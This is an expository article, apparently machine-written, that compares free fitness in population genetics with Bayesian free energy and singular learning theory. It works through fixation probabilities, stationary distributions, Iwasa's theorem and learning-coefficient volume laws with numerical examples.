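# Free fitness in population genetics and free energy in Bayesian learning theory

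## Background: evolving populations, Bayesian learning and free energy in physics

Free fitness in population genetics and free energy in Bayesian learning theory each combine how good an outcome is with how many underlying states produce it. Many DNA sequences give rise to the same molecular shape, and many settings of a neural network's parameters give rise to the same behavior. An outcome that many states share may therefore turn up more often than a better outcome that only a few states share. Both theories describe how much the number of underlying states, and not only their quality, determines what evolution or learning finds. They do so with an expression of the same form as the older free energy of statistical physics, which weighs the energy of a system's microscopic arrangements against their number.

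### Genotypes, phenotypes and fitness

A genotype is a heritable sequence, such as a stretch of DNA, and a phenotype is the trait it produces. Mutation changes the genotype, selection acts on the phenotype, and many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. RNA is a standard example. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of base that folds into a pattern of paired bases, and different chains often fold into the same pattern. In *From genotypes to organisms*, Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) review computer models of how RNA sequences map to folded patterns, and of similar maps for proteins and gene networks. These models share a strong bias, in that some phenotypes have many orders of magnitude more genotypes than others. Single mutations often connect genotypes of equal fitness into a network, called a neutral network, along which a population can change its sequence a good deal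 without losing fitness.

Such differences can be large because there are so many possible sequences. One case in Kinney (2026), *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak*, is a stretch of 75 bases that controls a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. It has 4^75 possible versions, or about 10^45. Kinney uses a model in which each position contributes separately to fitness, and counts how many sequences lie near each level of fitness. Typically a single sequence has the highest fitness. As fitness decreases from this maximum, the number of sequences rises very steeply at first and then more gradually.

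Biologists disagree about how much these numbers matter. Manrubia and colleagues describe, and then question, a traditional argument that a fitter phenotype outgrows its rivals exponentially, so any difference in how often mutation produces the two soon becomes negligible. This reasoning applies only once the fitter phenotype has appeared, and a phenotype with very few genotypes may take a long time to appear. Field observations rarely settle the disagreement, because biologists see only the traits that evolved, not those that could have arisen but didn't.

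Fitness measures reproductive success. In *Population Genetics and Evolution*, Krug (2018) explains it with the Moran model, which describes a population of fixed size N. At each step, one individual is chosen with probability proportional to its fitness and copies itself, and one individual dies at random. If type A has fitness 1 + s and type B has fitness 1, s is the selection coefficient of A. The other common model, Wright–Fisher, replaces the whole population in one step, and the two are largely equivalent for large N. Fitness multiplies from one generation to the next, so theorists often work with its natural logarithm, the log fitness (F), which adds.

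A new mutation starts out in a single individual, so its survival depends heavily on chance. Even when A and B are equally fit, their numbers change at random, because each generation of a finite population is a random sample of the possible offspring. This is genetic drift. Eventually one type dies out and the other makes up the whole population, which biologists call fixation. A neutral mutation, one with no effect on fitness, reaches fixation with probability 1/N. In a large Moran population, a mutation with a small advantage s reaches fixation with probability about s, so one that raises fitness by 2% still disappears about 98 times in 100.

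Drift also allows some harmful mutations to become fixed, especially in small populations. In a population of 100, Krug's formula gives a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% a 0.58% chance of fixation, compared with 1% for a neutral mutation. In a population of 1,000, the same harmful mutation is less than 1/2,000 as likely to become fixed as a neutral one.

The theory of free fitness applies most directly in the weak-mutation regime, where mutations are so rare that each one reaches fixation or disappears before the next arises. The population then carries a single genotype nearly all the time and occasionally jumps to another. Over time, the probability of finding the population at each genotype settles to a constant value, and these probabilities make up the stationary distribution.

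### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them to reduce the loss (L), the average error on a set of examples. Here the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct answer. The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

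Many parameter settings can compute the same function, just as many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. In a simple example from *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), one column of a parameter matrix is zero, so the network does not use one of its internal signals, and the parameters that produce this signal can take any value. Besides these exact duplicates, a large network has a vast number of settings that fit the training examples perfectly but differ widely on other inputs. Large networks can even reach zero error on training examples with random labels, so a perfect fit is weak evidence about what a network will do with new inputs.

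Bayesian learning replaces the single trained network with a probability distribution over all parameter settings. It starts from a prior, which measures how plausible each setting is before any data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the data under a given setting; for n independent examples it equals e^(−nL). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior.

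Suppose two regions of parameter space hold 1% and 0.01% of the prior, and every setting in both gives the data the same likelihood. The likelihood multiplies both by the same factor, so the first region stays 100 times as probable as the second. More data will not change this as long as the two fit equally well. The Bayesian free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the prior-weighted likelihood summed over it, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, covers models in which different parameters give the same predictions. It describes how the free energy changes as the number of data points, n, grows, using a measure of solution volume called the learning coefficient.

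Ties of this kind matter for the goals that AI systems learn, because different goals can earn the same reward in training. Levine describes a program that learned to play a video game by trial and reward. Its designers wanted it to collect a coin, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and moving right were equally good policies. The program learned to move right, which became apparent once the coin was somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The reward did not distinguish between the two goals, so something else about the training must have. One candidate is the number of parameter settings that produce each goal.

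### The Boltzmann distribution

Statistical physics deals with systems that have far too many microscopic arrangements, or microstates, for anyone to follow individually. It gives each one a probability instead. For a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T, a microstate i with energy E_i has the probability

p_i = e^(−E_i / k_BT) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution. The constant k_B converts temperature into units of energy, and Z is the sum of the exponential terms (the Boltzmann factors) over all microstates, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *A First Exposure to Statistical Mechanics for Life Scientists* (Garcia, Kondev and colleagues, 2007) treats it as the basic law of statistical mechanics, much as Newton's second law is for mechanics. Microstates with lower energy are always more probable, and the temperature determines by how much. Near 300 K,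 roughly the temperature of living things, k_BT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, and any single microstate whose energy exceeds the lowest by much more than that is very rare.

But an observable outcome usually covers many microstates. A toy protein might have one folded arrangement with energy 0 and 1,000 unfolded arrangements with energy 10 each, in units where k_B equals 1. At temperature 1, the folded arrangement has a Boltzmann factor of 1, and each unfolded arrangement has a factor of e^(−10), or about 0.000045. The 1,000 unfolded factors add up to about 0.045, so the protein is folded about 96% of the time. At temperature 2, each unfolded factor rises to e^(−5), or about 0.0067. They now add up to about 6.7, so the protein is folded only about 13% of the time.

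| Temperature | Weight of the folded arrangement | Total weight of the unfolded arrangements | Probability of being folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.045 | 96% |
| 1.45 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.7 | 13% |

Even at temperature 2, the folded arrangement is the most probable one, about 148 times as probable as any particular unfolded arrangement. But an observer would usually find the protein unfolded, because there are 1,000 unfolded arrangements. As the temperature rises without limit, energy differences matter less and the probability that the protein is folded falls toward 1 in 1,001, the folded state's share of the arrangements. Near zero temperature, the protein is almost certainly folded, however many unfolded arrangements there are.

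### From the example to free energy

Free energy puts the energy and the number of arrangements on one scale. If an outcome consists of W microstates that all have energy E, its total weight is W e^(−E/k_BT). Since W is the same as e^(ln W), the count can move into the exponent:

W e^(−E/k_BT) = e^(−(E − k_BT ln W)/k_BT)

Physicists call k_B ln W the entropy, S. The quantity in the inner brackets is then

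free energy = E − TS

and the probability of the outcome is proportional to e^(−free energy/k_BT). A group of many microstates thus behaves like a single microstate whose energy is its free energy. In the toy protein the folded outcome has an entropy of zero and a free energy of zero. The unfolded outcome has an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9. Its free energy is 10 − 6.9 = 3.1 at temperature 1, higher than that of the folded outcome, and 10 − 13.8 = −3.8 at temperature 2, which is lower. The two are equal at a temperature of 10/6.9, or about 1.45, where the protein is as likely to be folded as not.

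The microstates in a group can have different energies. In general, the free energy of a group is −k_BT times the logarithm of the sum of its Boltzmann factors. This still equals energy minus temperature times entropy, where the energy is now the average energy and the entropy allows for unequal probabilities. Steane (2026) shows this for a whole system in *The main formulae in statistical thermal physics*.

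The width of a valley in an energy curve can play the same role as the number of states. The teaching page *Free energy and protein folding* compares two valleys, one narrow and deep, the other wide and shallow. If the narrow valley is four units deeper and ten times as stiff, its energy rises ten times as fast with the squared distance from its lowest point. By the page's formula, the narrow valley is then about 17 times as probable as the wide one at temperature 1, but a little less than half as probable at temperature 10. Neural network parameters vary continuously, so the comparison there is also between volumes, not counts.

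Living cells provide a real example of one good state among many poor ones. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, has to find the start of a gene on a long DNA molecule. Garcia and colleagues model *E. coli* DNA as about five million places where the enzyme can sit, with 500 to 2,000 copies of the enzyme in the cell. With 1,000 copies, there are 5,000 ordinary places per copy. By their formula, the start site must then bind the enzyme more strongly than an ordinary place does by k_BT ln 5,000, about 8.5 k_BT, to be occupied half of the time. They caution that the model is too simple because it gives all the ordinary places the same binding energy.

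### Signs and terms

Physical systems tend toward low energy, whereas selection raises fitness, so physics and population genetics use opposite signs, with log fitness taking the place of minus the energy. Free energy is energy minus an entropy term, and the most probable outcome minimizes it. The most probable phenotype instead maximizes free fitness, which is log fitness plus an entropy term. Kinney therefore describes free fitness as analogous to the negative of free energy. The entropy here is sequence entropy, the logarithm of the number of genotypes that produce a phenotype. Bayesian free energy has the same sign as in physics because lower loss is better, and the most probable region minimizes it. In every case, a larger number of underlying states makes an outcome more probable.

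Some terms and symbols have different meanings in different fields. Physics texts often write F for free energy, but here F stands for log fitness. Genetic drift is the random part of evolution, whereas "drift" in physics means the deterministic part of a motion, as de Vladar and Barton (2011) point out in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*. Neuroscientists also use a "variational free energy", which scores a belief against a single observation, and Levine warns against confusing it with the Bayesian kind.

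De Vladar and Barton trace the link between evolution and thermal physics to a 1931 result of the geneticist Sewall Wright, which takes the Boltzmann form if one reads the logarithm of a population's mean fitness as minus the energy and 1/2N as the temperature. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that the analogy is mathematically precise for certain models. However, the Boltzmann distribution describes a system in equilibrium with its surroundings, while Fisher, Lässig and Shraiman (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics and statistical physics*, describe real genomes as far from equilibrium, with many mutations that affect fitness constantly arising and coexisting. Bayesian learning also involves an idealization, since gradient descent ends with one setting of the parameters and is not guaranteed to reach each region with the probability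 the posterior assigns to it.

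## Theory: how free fitness follows from mutation, selection and drift

In the weak-mutation regime, a population's genotype changes by substitutions, in which a new mutation reaches fixation and replaces the old genotype. The rates of these substitutions determine the stationary distribution over genotypes, and free fitness follows from summing that distribution over all the genotypes that produce a phenotype.

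### From fixation probabilities to a stationary distribution

Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, derive the distribution for haploid populations, in which each individual has one copy of every gene. If an individual of genotype i produces mutants of genotype j at rate μ_ij, a population of N individuals produces them at rate Nμ_ij. Each mutant reaches fixation with a probability φ that depends on N and on the fitness ratio r = f_j/f_i. The substitution rate from i to j is therefore

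W_ij = N μ_ij φ(f_j/f_i)

When the two genotypes are equally fit, φ is 1/N. Population size then cancels, and neutral substitutions occur at the mutation rate.

In the Moran model, the fixation probability is

φ(r) = (1 − r^(−1)) / (1 − r^(−N))

The reverse mutation has the fitness ratio 1/r. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves a simple power:

φ(r) / φ(1/r) = r^(N−1)

In a population of 100, for instance, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has a 0.58% chance of fixation, while the reverse mutation has a 1.58% chance. The second chance is 2.70 times the first, a ratio equal to (1/0.99)^99.

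The next step uses detailed balance, the condition that in the long run the population moves from i to j exactly as often as it moves from j to i. If π_i is the long-run probability of genotype i, this means

π_i W_ij = π_j W_ji

When every pair of genotypes is in balance, no probability changes, so the distribution is stationary. Manhart and colleagues assume that mutation alone, without selection, already satisfies such a condition with its own distribution m_i, the neutral distribution. This gives m_i μ_ij = m_j μ_ji. Combining the two conditions with the fixation ratio gives

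π_j / π_i = (m_j / m_i) (f_j / f_i)^ν

with ν = N − 1 in the Moran model. The only distribution with these ratios is

π_i = m_i f_i^ν / Z = m_i e^(νF_i) / Z

where F_i is log fitness and Z is the normalizing sum. This is the Boltzmann distribution with 1/ν in place of the temperature. The fitness function can take any form. Lässig (2007), in *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics*, proves the result for fitness that depends on the whole sequence, which extends an earlier proof for positions that selection acts on independently.

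The pattern of mutations between genotypes enters this formula only through m_i. If mutation is unbiased, the relative odds of two genotypes don't depend on how many mutations separate them. The pattern does affect how long a population takes to approach the distribution. Manhart and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly a million years for a site of about ten DNA bases in a microbe with a population of a million and a generation time of about an hour.

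### The value of ν

Manhart and colleagues also derive the power law without assuming the Moran model. If detailed balance holds under selection, the fixation ratio for two successive changes in fitness must equal the product of their separate ratios. If the ratio also depends only on r and N, it must be a power of r. Conversely, a power law guarantees detailed balance if mutation alone satisfies it.

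The Wright–Fisher model fits the law only approximately, with ν = 2(N − 1). The factor of two arises because drift per generation is half as strong as in the Moran model. Manhart and colleagues computed fixation probabilities numerically and found that the logarithm of the fixation ratio stays within 5% of the power law for fitness ratios from 0.098 to 10.2. That range includes even the nearly fourfold gains measured in viruses that infect bacteria, as the viruses adapted to new conditions. If population size fluctuates quickly, the harmonic mean of the sizes, which small values pull down, replaces N.

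*A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence* (Khatri and Goldstein, 2015) uses ν = 2(2N_e − 1), or about 4N_e, for a diploid population, in which each individual has two copies of every gene. The effective population size, N_e, is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. In all these cases ν grows in proportion to population size, so a larger population follows fitness more closely.

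### Adding up the genotypes

Selection acts on the phenotype, so all Ω genotypes of a phenotype have the same log fitness F. If mutation is unbiased, they also have the same neutral probability, and each has the same weight, e^(νF). Khatri and Goldstein add these weights to get the probability of the phenotype:

P = Ω e^(νF) / Z = e^(νΦ) / Z

Φ = F + S/ν, where S = ln Ω

Φ is the free fitness of the phenotype, and S is its sequence entropy.

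The outcome depends strongly on population size. For example, say phenotype A has 1,000 genotypes and 1% higher fitness than phenotype B, which has 1,000,000 genotypes. If the log fitness of B is set to zero, that of A is ln 1.01, or about 0.00995, and the odds of A against B are 1.01^ν/1,000.

| ν | N (haploid Wright–Fisher) | Φ of A | Φ of B | Odds A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 101 | 0.0445 | 0.0691 | 0.007 |
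| 694 | 348 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,001 | 0.0134 | 0.0069 | 440,000 |

At ν = 200, any particular genotype of A is still about seven times as probable as any particular genotype of B. But B has a thousand times as many genotypes, so the population spends more than 99% of its time with phenotype B. The two phenotypes are equally likely when 1.01^ν equals 1,000, at ν ≈ 694, which corresponds to a population of about 350. Above that size, the odds shift quickly toward A because ν is in the exponent, and a population of 1,000 almost never has B.

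A phenotype produced by more sequences can outweigh a fitter one only if its log fitness is lower by less than the difference in sequence entropy divided by ν. The set of all 75-base DNA sequences has an entropy of 75 ln 4, or about 104. In a haploid Wright–Fisher population of a million, even a phenotype produced by nearly all of these sequences could outweigh a single fittest sequence only if its log fitness were lower by less than about 0.00005. In a population of 101, the limit is 0.52. Sequence entropy therefore matters mainly in small populations or when fitness differences are very small.

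When phenotypes form a graded series, the most probable one is often a compromise between high fitness and a large number of possible sequences. Khatri and Goldstein model a protein that controls a gene by binding to DNA. They represent the protein and the DNA site as two binary strings, and log fitness falls with the number of mismatches, r, as −κr²/2. Above a set limit on r, the organism is not viable. With 20 positions, there is one way to have no mismatches, 20 ways to have one and 15,504 ways to have five. If κ is 0.001 and the limit on r is high enough, the most probable number of mismatches is five in a diploid population of 50 and one in a population of 1,000. Even in the larger population, one mismatch is 2.7 times as probable as none, because the 20 ways of having it outweigh the small loss of fitness.

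### Load and the balance of substitutions

Genetic load is the difference between the highest possible fitness and the average fitness of a population. Sella and Hirsh showed that the stationary distribution gives the expected load, since it gives the probability of every genotype. In the example of A and B, the average log fitness is below the best value by 0.0099 at ν = 200, 0.0050 at ν = 694, and about 0.00000002 at ν = 2,000. The load in the smallest population is nearly the whole fitness difference between the phenotypes, and it persists however long the population evolves.

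Sella and Hirsh also concluded that beneficial and harmful substitutions must occur equally often under detailed balance. The population moves from genotype i to genotype j as often as from j to i. If j is fitter, the move to j is beneficial and the move back is harmful, so the two kinds are equally frequent for each pair and therefore in total. The Moran population of 100, with two genotypes that differ in fitness by 1%, carries the fitter genotype 73% of the time. It leaves that genotype at 0.58 times the mutation rate and the other at 1.58 times, so substitutions in each direction occur at 0.43 times the mutation rate (0.73 × 0.58 and 0.27 × 1.58).

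This contradicts a tenet of the geneticist Tomoko Ohta's nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that most substitutions are slightly harmful. Extracts from Sella and Hirsh's paper, posted online as *markovian* (2010), describe how, under that theory, an occasional large step up in fitness might offset many small steps down and so prevent steady decline. At steady state on a fixed set of fitness values, however, each step down is exactly as frequent as its reversal. According to the extracts, many deductions from the nearly neutral theory survive this correction. The equality requires a constant environment, since a population that is still adapting accumulates more beneficial substitutions than harmful ones.

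### Iwasa's theorem

*Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (Iwasa, 1988) defines a free fitness for any Markov process (a random process in which the next move depends only on the present state) whose stationary distribution gives every state a positive probability. This free fitness never decreases over time and reaches its maximum at the stationary distribution. The applications include allele frequencies at a single gene, quantitative traits, molecular evolution and ecological succession.

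The proof rests on relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p_i is the present probability of state i and π_i is its steady-state probability, the relative entropy is

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i/π_i)

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, prove in full that it cannot grow. Their argument, slightly rearranged, goes as follows.

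Write x_i for the ratio p_i/π_i. The process moves probability from state j to state i at rate p_j W_ji, and each unit moved changes D by ln x_i − ln x_j. The total rate of change is therefore

dD/dt = Σ p_j W_ji ln(x_i/x_j)

where the sum covers all pairs of different states. The logarithm of a positive number s is never greater than s − 1. Replacing each logarithm by this upper bound, and using p_j = π_j x_j, gives

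dD/dt ≤ Σ π_j W_ji (x_i − x_j)

The right-hand side is zero, so D never increases. The first part multiplies each x_i by the total steady-state flow into state i, and the second part subtracts each x_j times the total steady-state flow out of state j. These parts cancel because the steady-state flows into and out of each state are equal.

To turn this into free fitness, write the steady state as π_i = e^(νG_i)/Z. Iwasa calls G_i the index of state i. The free fitness of a distribution p is its average index plus its entropy divided by ν:

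Φ[p] = Σ p_i G_i − (1/ν) Σ p_i ln p_i = (ln Z − D)/ν

Since Z and ν are constant, Φ[p] rises whenever D falls. For substitutions under unbiased mutation, the index is log fitness. The proof needs only the total flow into each state to equal the total flow out, so it does not use detailed balance. Baez and Pollard add that every starting distribution approaches the steady state if there is only one, but not necessarily if there are several.

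Free fitness can rise while expected log fitness falls. In the example with ν = 200, a population that starts with a single genotype of A has a free fitness of 0.010, all of it from log fitness. Over time, the population becomes more likely to have phenotype B, so its expected log fitness falls from 0.010 to less than 0.0001, while the free fitness of its probability distribution rises to 0.069. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) draws the same distinction, stating that no universal law makes fitness increase in evolution and that results like Iwasa's depend on the assumptions of the model.

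The theorem's generality also limits its biological content. Any distribution with positive probabilities has an index, because the logarithm of each probability can serve as one. The terms are then only a metaphor, as Baez and Pollard point out about energy and temperature in such models. The theorem becomes informative when the index has an independent meaning. In the weak-mutation regime, the index is log fitness, which biologists can measure without knowing the stationary distribution.

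### Different quantities called free fitness

The free fitness in Iwasa's theorem is defined for a probability distribution, while the Φ = F + S/ν of Khatri and Goldstein is defined for a single phenotype. Kinney uses the name for a third quantity, the logarithm of the normalizing sum Z, and simple relations connect all three.

A distribution spread evenly over only the genotypes of phenotype A has average log fitness F_A and entropy ln Ω_A, so its free fitness under Iwasa's definition equals the free fitness of the phenotype. The maximum of Iwasa's free fitness over all distributions is (ln Z)/ν, which is Kinney's quantity divided by ν. If the sum in Z covered only the genotypes of A, (ln Z)/ν would also equal the free fitness of A.

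At the crossover in the worked example, A and B each have a free fitness of 0.0199. The stationary distribution, which splits its probability equally between them, has a free fitness of 0.0209. The extra 0.0010 is ln 2 divided by ν and comes from the uncertainty about which phenotype the population has. Kinney's version of the stationary distribution's free fitness is 14.5 here because it omits the division by ν.

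Iwasa's theorem therefore applies to the distribution that describes many independent populations, or a single population whose state is uncertain. The free fitness of this distribution rises steadily, but the free fitness of a population's current phenotype can fall. A single population can move from A to B and back many times, and at ν = 200 each return to A lowers its phenotype's free fitness.

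Authors also define the distribution over different states. *Effective potential reveals evolutionary trajectories in complex fitness landscapes* (2019) distinguishes Sella and Hirsh's version, defined over genotypes, from Iwasa's, defined over allele frequencies (the shares of a population that carry each variant of a gene). In *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection*, Nourmohammad, Schiffels and Lässig (2013) multiply free fitness by 2N and measure entropy relative to the neutral distribution. When the neutral distribution is uniform, their entropy differs from ordinary entropy only by a constant.

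### Biased and irreversible mutation

Counting genotypes is correct only if mutation alone would visit them all equally often, but real mutation tends to favor some bases over others. The general rule replaces Ω with the sum of m_i, the neutral probabilities of a phenotype's genotypes. According to *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*, Berg, Willmann and Lässig, who found the analogy with statistical physics independently in 2004, treated this bias as a "mutational entropy". Sella and Hirsh treated it as a chemical potential, which physicists use when a system exchanges particles with its surroundings. The two treatments are essentially equivalent.

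The bias can be as large as the differences in number that it modifies. If mutation makes one of two letters twice as common as the other, a sequence of ten favored letters has 2^10, or 1,024, times the neutral probability of ten disfavored ones, slightly more than the thousandfold difference between A and B. In *Dynamics of Transcription Factor Binding Site Evolution*, the entropy term for a DNA site with a given number of mismatches likewise depends on both how many sequences have that many mismatches and how those sequences connect. For point mutations, which change one base at a time, the term reduces to the logarithm of a binomial probability.

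The derivation still holds when mutation is biased, but it fails when mutation is irreversible. In an extreme case, there are three genotypes, and mutations go only from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, all at the same rate. Without selection, each genotype has a probability of one third, but probability circulates in one direction, so detailed balance fails. If C is fitter than the other two by a factor of 1/0.99 in a Moran population of 100, the power law predicts probabilities of 21% for A, 21% for B and 57% for C. The actual stationary probabilities are 30%, 19% and 51%. A is more common than B, although they are equally fit, because the population leaves B quickly for the fitter C.

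Biologists usually assume reversible mutation for convenience. Nourmohammad and colleagues note that the assumption is part of all standard models of neutral mutation and reduces the number of independent rates among the four DNA bases from twelve to nine. Manhart and colleagues see no obvious reason why the biochemistry of copying and repairing DNA should satisfy it. Recent work still relies on the assumption. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* uses the same stationary distribution to draw maps of genotypes and typically sets all mutation rates equal unless mutation bias is the subject. Iwasa's theorem still holds when mutation is irreversible, but the index is then no longer log fitness plus a simple correction for bias.

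### Population structure

In both the Moran and Wright–Fisher models, every individual competes with every other. In *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution*, Sharma, Das and colleagues (2025) placed individuals on the nodes of a graph, where each could replace only its neighbors. They found that some graphs, which they call amplifiers of fixation, give every mutation, beneficial or harmful, a better chance of fixation than a well-mixed population does. Populations on these graphs reached lower fitness in the long run, while those on suppressors of fixation, which reduce the chance for every mutation, reached higher fitness.

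The derivation of free fitness offers an explanation, because the stationary distribution depends on the ratio of forward to backward fixation probabilities. Doubling both would speed up evolution without changing the stationary distribution. If a structure raises the fixation probability of harmful mutations by a larger factor than that of beneficial ones, the ratio falls, and so does ν.

The star graph, in which one central node is the only neighbor of all the others, is an example of this. In one of the rules that Sharma and colleagues study, a random individual dies, its neighbors compete to replace it, and any mutant offspring stays at the parent's node. The central individual reproduces most often, so new mutations usually appear in the center, where they can spread easily. For a very large star, Sharma and colleagues derive a fixation probability of r/(1 + r). The reverse mutation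 has probability 1/(1 + r), so the ratio of the two is exactly r, and the power law holds with ν = 1 however many individuals there are. Under the same rule, their formula for a well-mixed population gives ν = N − 2. In the example of A and B, a well-mixed population of a few thousand would almost always have phenotype A, whereas on a very large star the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favor of B.

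Small stars follow the power law only approximately. For a star of ten individuals, the formulas of Sharma and colleagues give a fixation ratio of 1.75 for a mutation that doubles fitness. Two successive doublings give 3.07, but a single mutation that quadruples fitness gives 2.92. If genotypes with fitness 1, 2 and 4 can all mutate into one another, this mismatch breaks detailed balance and produces a small net flow up through the two doublings and back down in a single step. Manhart and colleagues call this kind of loop a strange consequence of irreversible evolution, since part of it must run from a fitter genotype to a less fit one. For small fitness differences, the discrepancy is negligible and the ten-node star behaves like a population with ν of about 0.8, compared with 8 in a well-mixed population of ten. Population structure can therefore change the weight of sequence entropy about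 tenfold while leaving the form of the law nearly unchanged.

### When several mutations coexist

The weak-mutation regime requires the product of the mutation rate per base, the population size and the sequence length to be much smaller than one. Nourmohammad and colleagues take 0.01 as a typical value for the mutation rate times the population size, so the regime covers sequences of up to about ten bases, such as the binding sites of simple organisms. For a sequence of 75 bases, the full product would be 0.75, and a second mutation would often arise before the first became fixed or disappeared.

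The distribution also has Boltzmann form when recombination, the exchange of DNA between individuals' genomes, is fast enough to shuffle all the variants. The frequencies of the variants then describe the state of the population completely. Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, start from Sewall Wright's formula for the stationary distribution of these frequencies, in which a separate function represents mutation. In the version that Nourmohammad and colleagues give for two variants at each site, the neutral weight of a frequency y is [y(1 − y)]^(2μN − 1), where μ is the mutation rate per site. This weight is greatest near frequencies of zero and one if 2μN is below one, so each site is usually close to fixation, and at intermediate frequencies if 2μN is above one. The mutation rate thus helps determine which states are common without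 selection, whereas in the weak-mutation formula only the relative rates of different mutations matter.

Barton and Coe distinguish two entropies. One measures how far the distribution of allele frequencies departs from the one expected under drift alone, and it appears in a free fitness that rises over time. The other measures the volume of possible allele frequencies consistent with an observed distribution of traits. This second entropy is the closer counterpart of sequence entropy because it counts the ways of producing a trait. The two converge when a trait depends on so many variants that it stays near its expected value. Barton and Coe also found that populations tend toward traits that many combinations of allele frequencies can produce, which may leave them well below peak fitness. They illustrate this with a simple model of genetic redundancy. The central result of the weak-mutation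 theory therefore does not depend on populations carrying one genotype at a time.

The analogy does not hold between these two cases. When a population carries many variants close together on the same stretch of DNA, recombination cannot separate them, and selection on one affects the others. Nourmohammad and colleagues show that the general equation for genotype frequencies then has no equilibrium with detailed balance, even if fitness never changes. They model a trait that depends on many sites in a population without recombination. The trait's average and its variation within the population reach a joint stationary distribution, but a net flow of probability continues to circulate.

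The average and the variation each still follow a distribution of Boltzmann form, and simulations with 100 sites agree well with these distributions. However, the factor that replaces the neutral distribution for the average depends on how much variation remains in the population after selection. Selection therefore changes both factors of the formula, so one can no longer count the genotypes first and add the effect of fitness afterward.

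For deterministic models of mutation and selection, *Effective potential reveals evolutionary trajectories in complex fitness landscapes* constructs a quantity that falls steadily at any mutation rate. This quantity is a relative entropy, like Iwasa's, but it does not equal mean fitness plus a correction, so it does not express a trade-off between fitness and the number of genotypes.

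## Theory: how loss and solution volume combine in singular learning theory

For neural networks, the volume of parameter space corresponds to the number of genotypes, Ω. Singular learning theory (SLT) describes how much volume lies near each solution and how volume and loss together determine the posterior.

Write ρ(w) for the prior density at the parameter setting w, and L_n(w) for the average loss on the n training examples. The Bayesian free energy of a region U of parameter space is

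F_n(U) = −log ∫_U e^(−nL_n(w)) ρ(w) dw

where log is the natural logarithm and the subscript separates F_n from log fitness, F. The integral is the posterior weight of the region before rescaling, so the odds of region A against region B are e^(F_n(B) − F_n(A)). If the free energy of A is lower by 3, A is about 20 times as probable. A region can have a low free energy because its best settings fit the data very well, or because much of the prior lies on settings that fit nearly as well as the best.

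### Why neural networks are singular

A tiny network might multiply its input x by a weight b and then by a second weight a, giving the output abx. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. If the correct output is x, the best settings are those with ab = 1, which form a curve. If the correct output is always zero, the best settings are those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form two lines that cross at the origin. In this second case, if the data have Gaussian noise, the excess loss over the best settings is proportional to a²b².

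Larger networks have many more freedoms of this kind. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their weights does not change the function the network computes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) names symmetries, redundant parameters and rescaling as the main sources of these freedoms.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, so the second condition rules out directions in which the predictions stay the same to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian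 Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) classifies almost all models that extract hidden structure as singular.

Near the best setting of a regular model, the excess loss is shaped like a bowl, and classical statistics approximates the posterior there by a Gaussian distribution. A valley such as ab = 1 is flat along its length but curves upward across its width. Where the two zero-loss lines of a²b² cross, all the second derivatives are zero, so the loss has no such curvature in any direction.

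### The volume law

Let L(w) be the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data, w₀ a setting that minimizes it, and K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) the excess loss. V(ε) is the share of the prior on settings with an excess loss below ε. As ε goes to zero, it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, the number of parameters. Since ε is small, a lower λ means more volume.

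For K = w², with w uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the excess loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. The volume is therefore √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

For K = a²b², with both weights uniform between −1 and 1, the condition is |ab| < √ε. If |a| is below √ε, every value of b qualifies, which contributes √ε to the volume. If |a| is larger, |b| must be below √ε/|a|, and integrating over a contributes √ε log(1/√ε). The total is

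V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

As ε shrinks, the logarithm outgrows the 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Counting one half for each parameter would give λ = 1, which is correct for the bowl K = a² + b², where the good settings fill a circle of radius √ε and the volume is πε/4.

| Tolerance ε | V for w² | V for a²b² | V for a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.0079 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.000079 |
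| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0079 | 0.00000079 |

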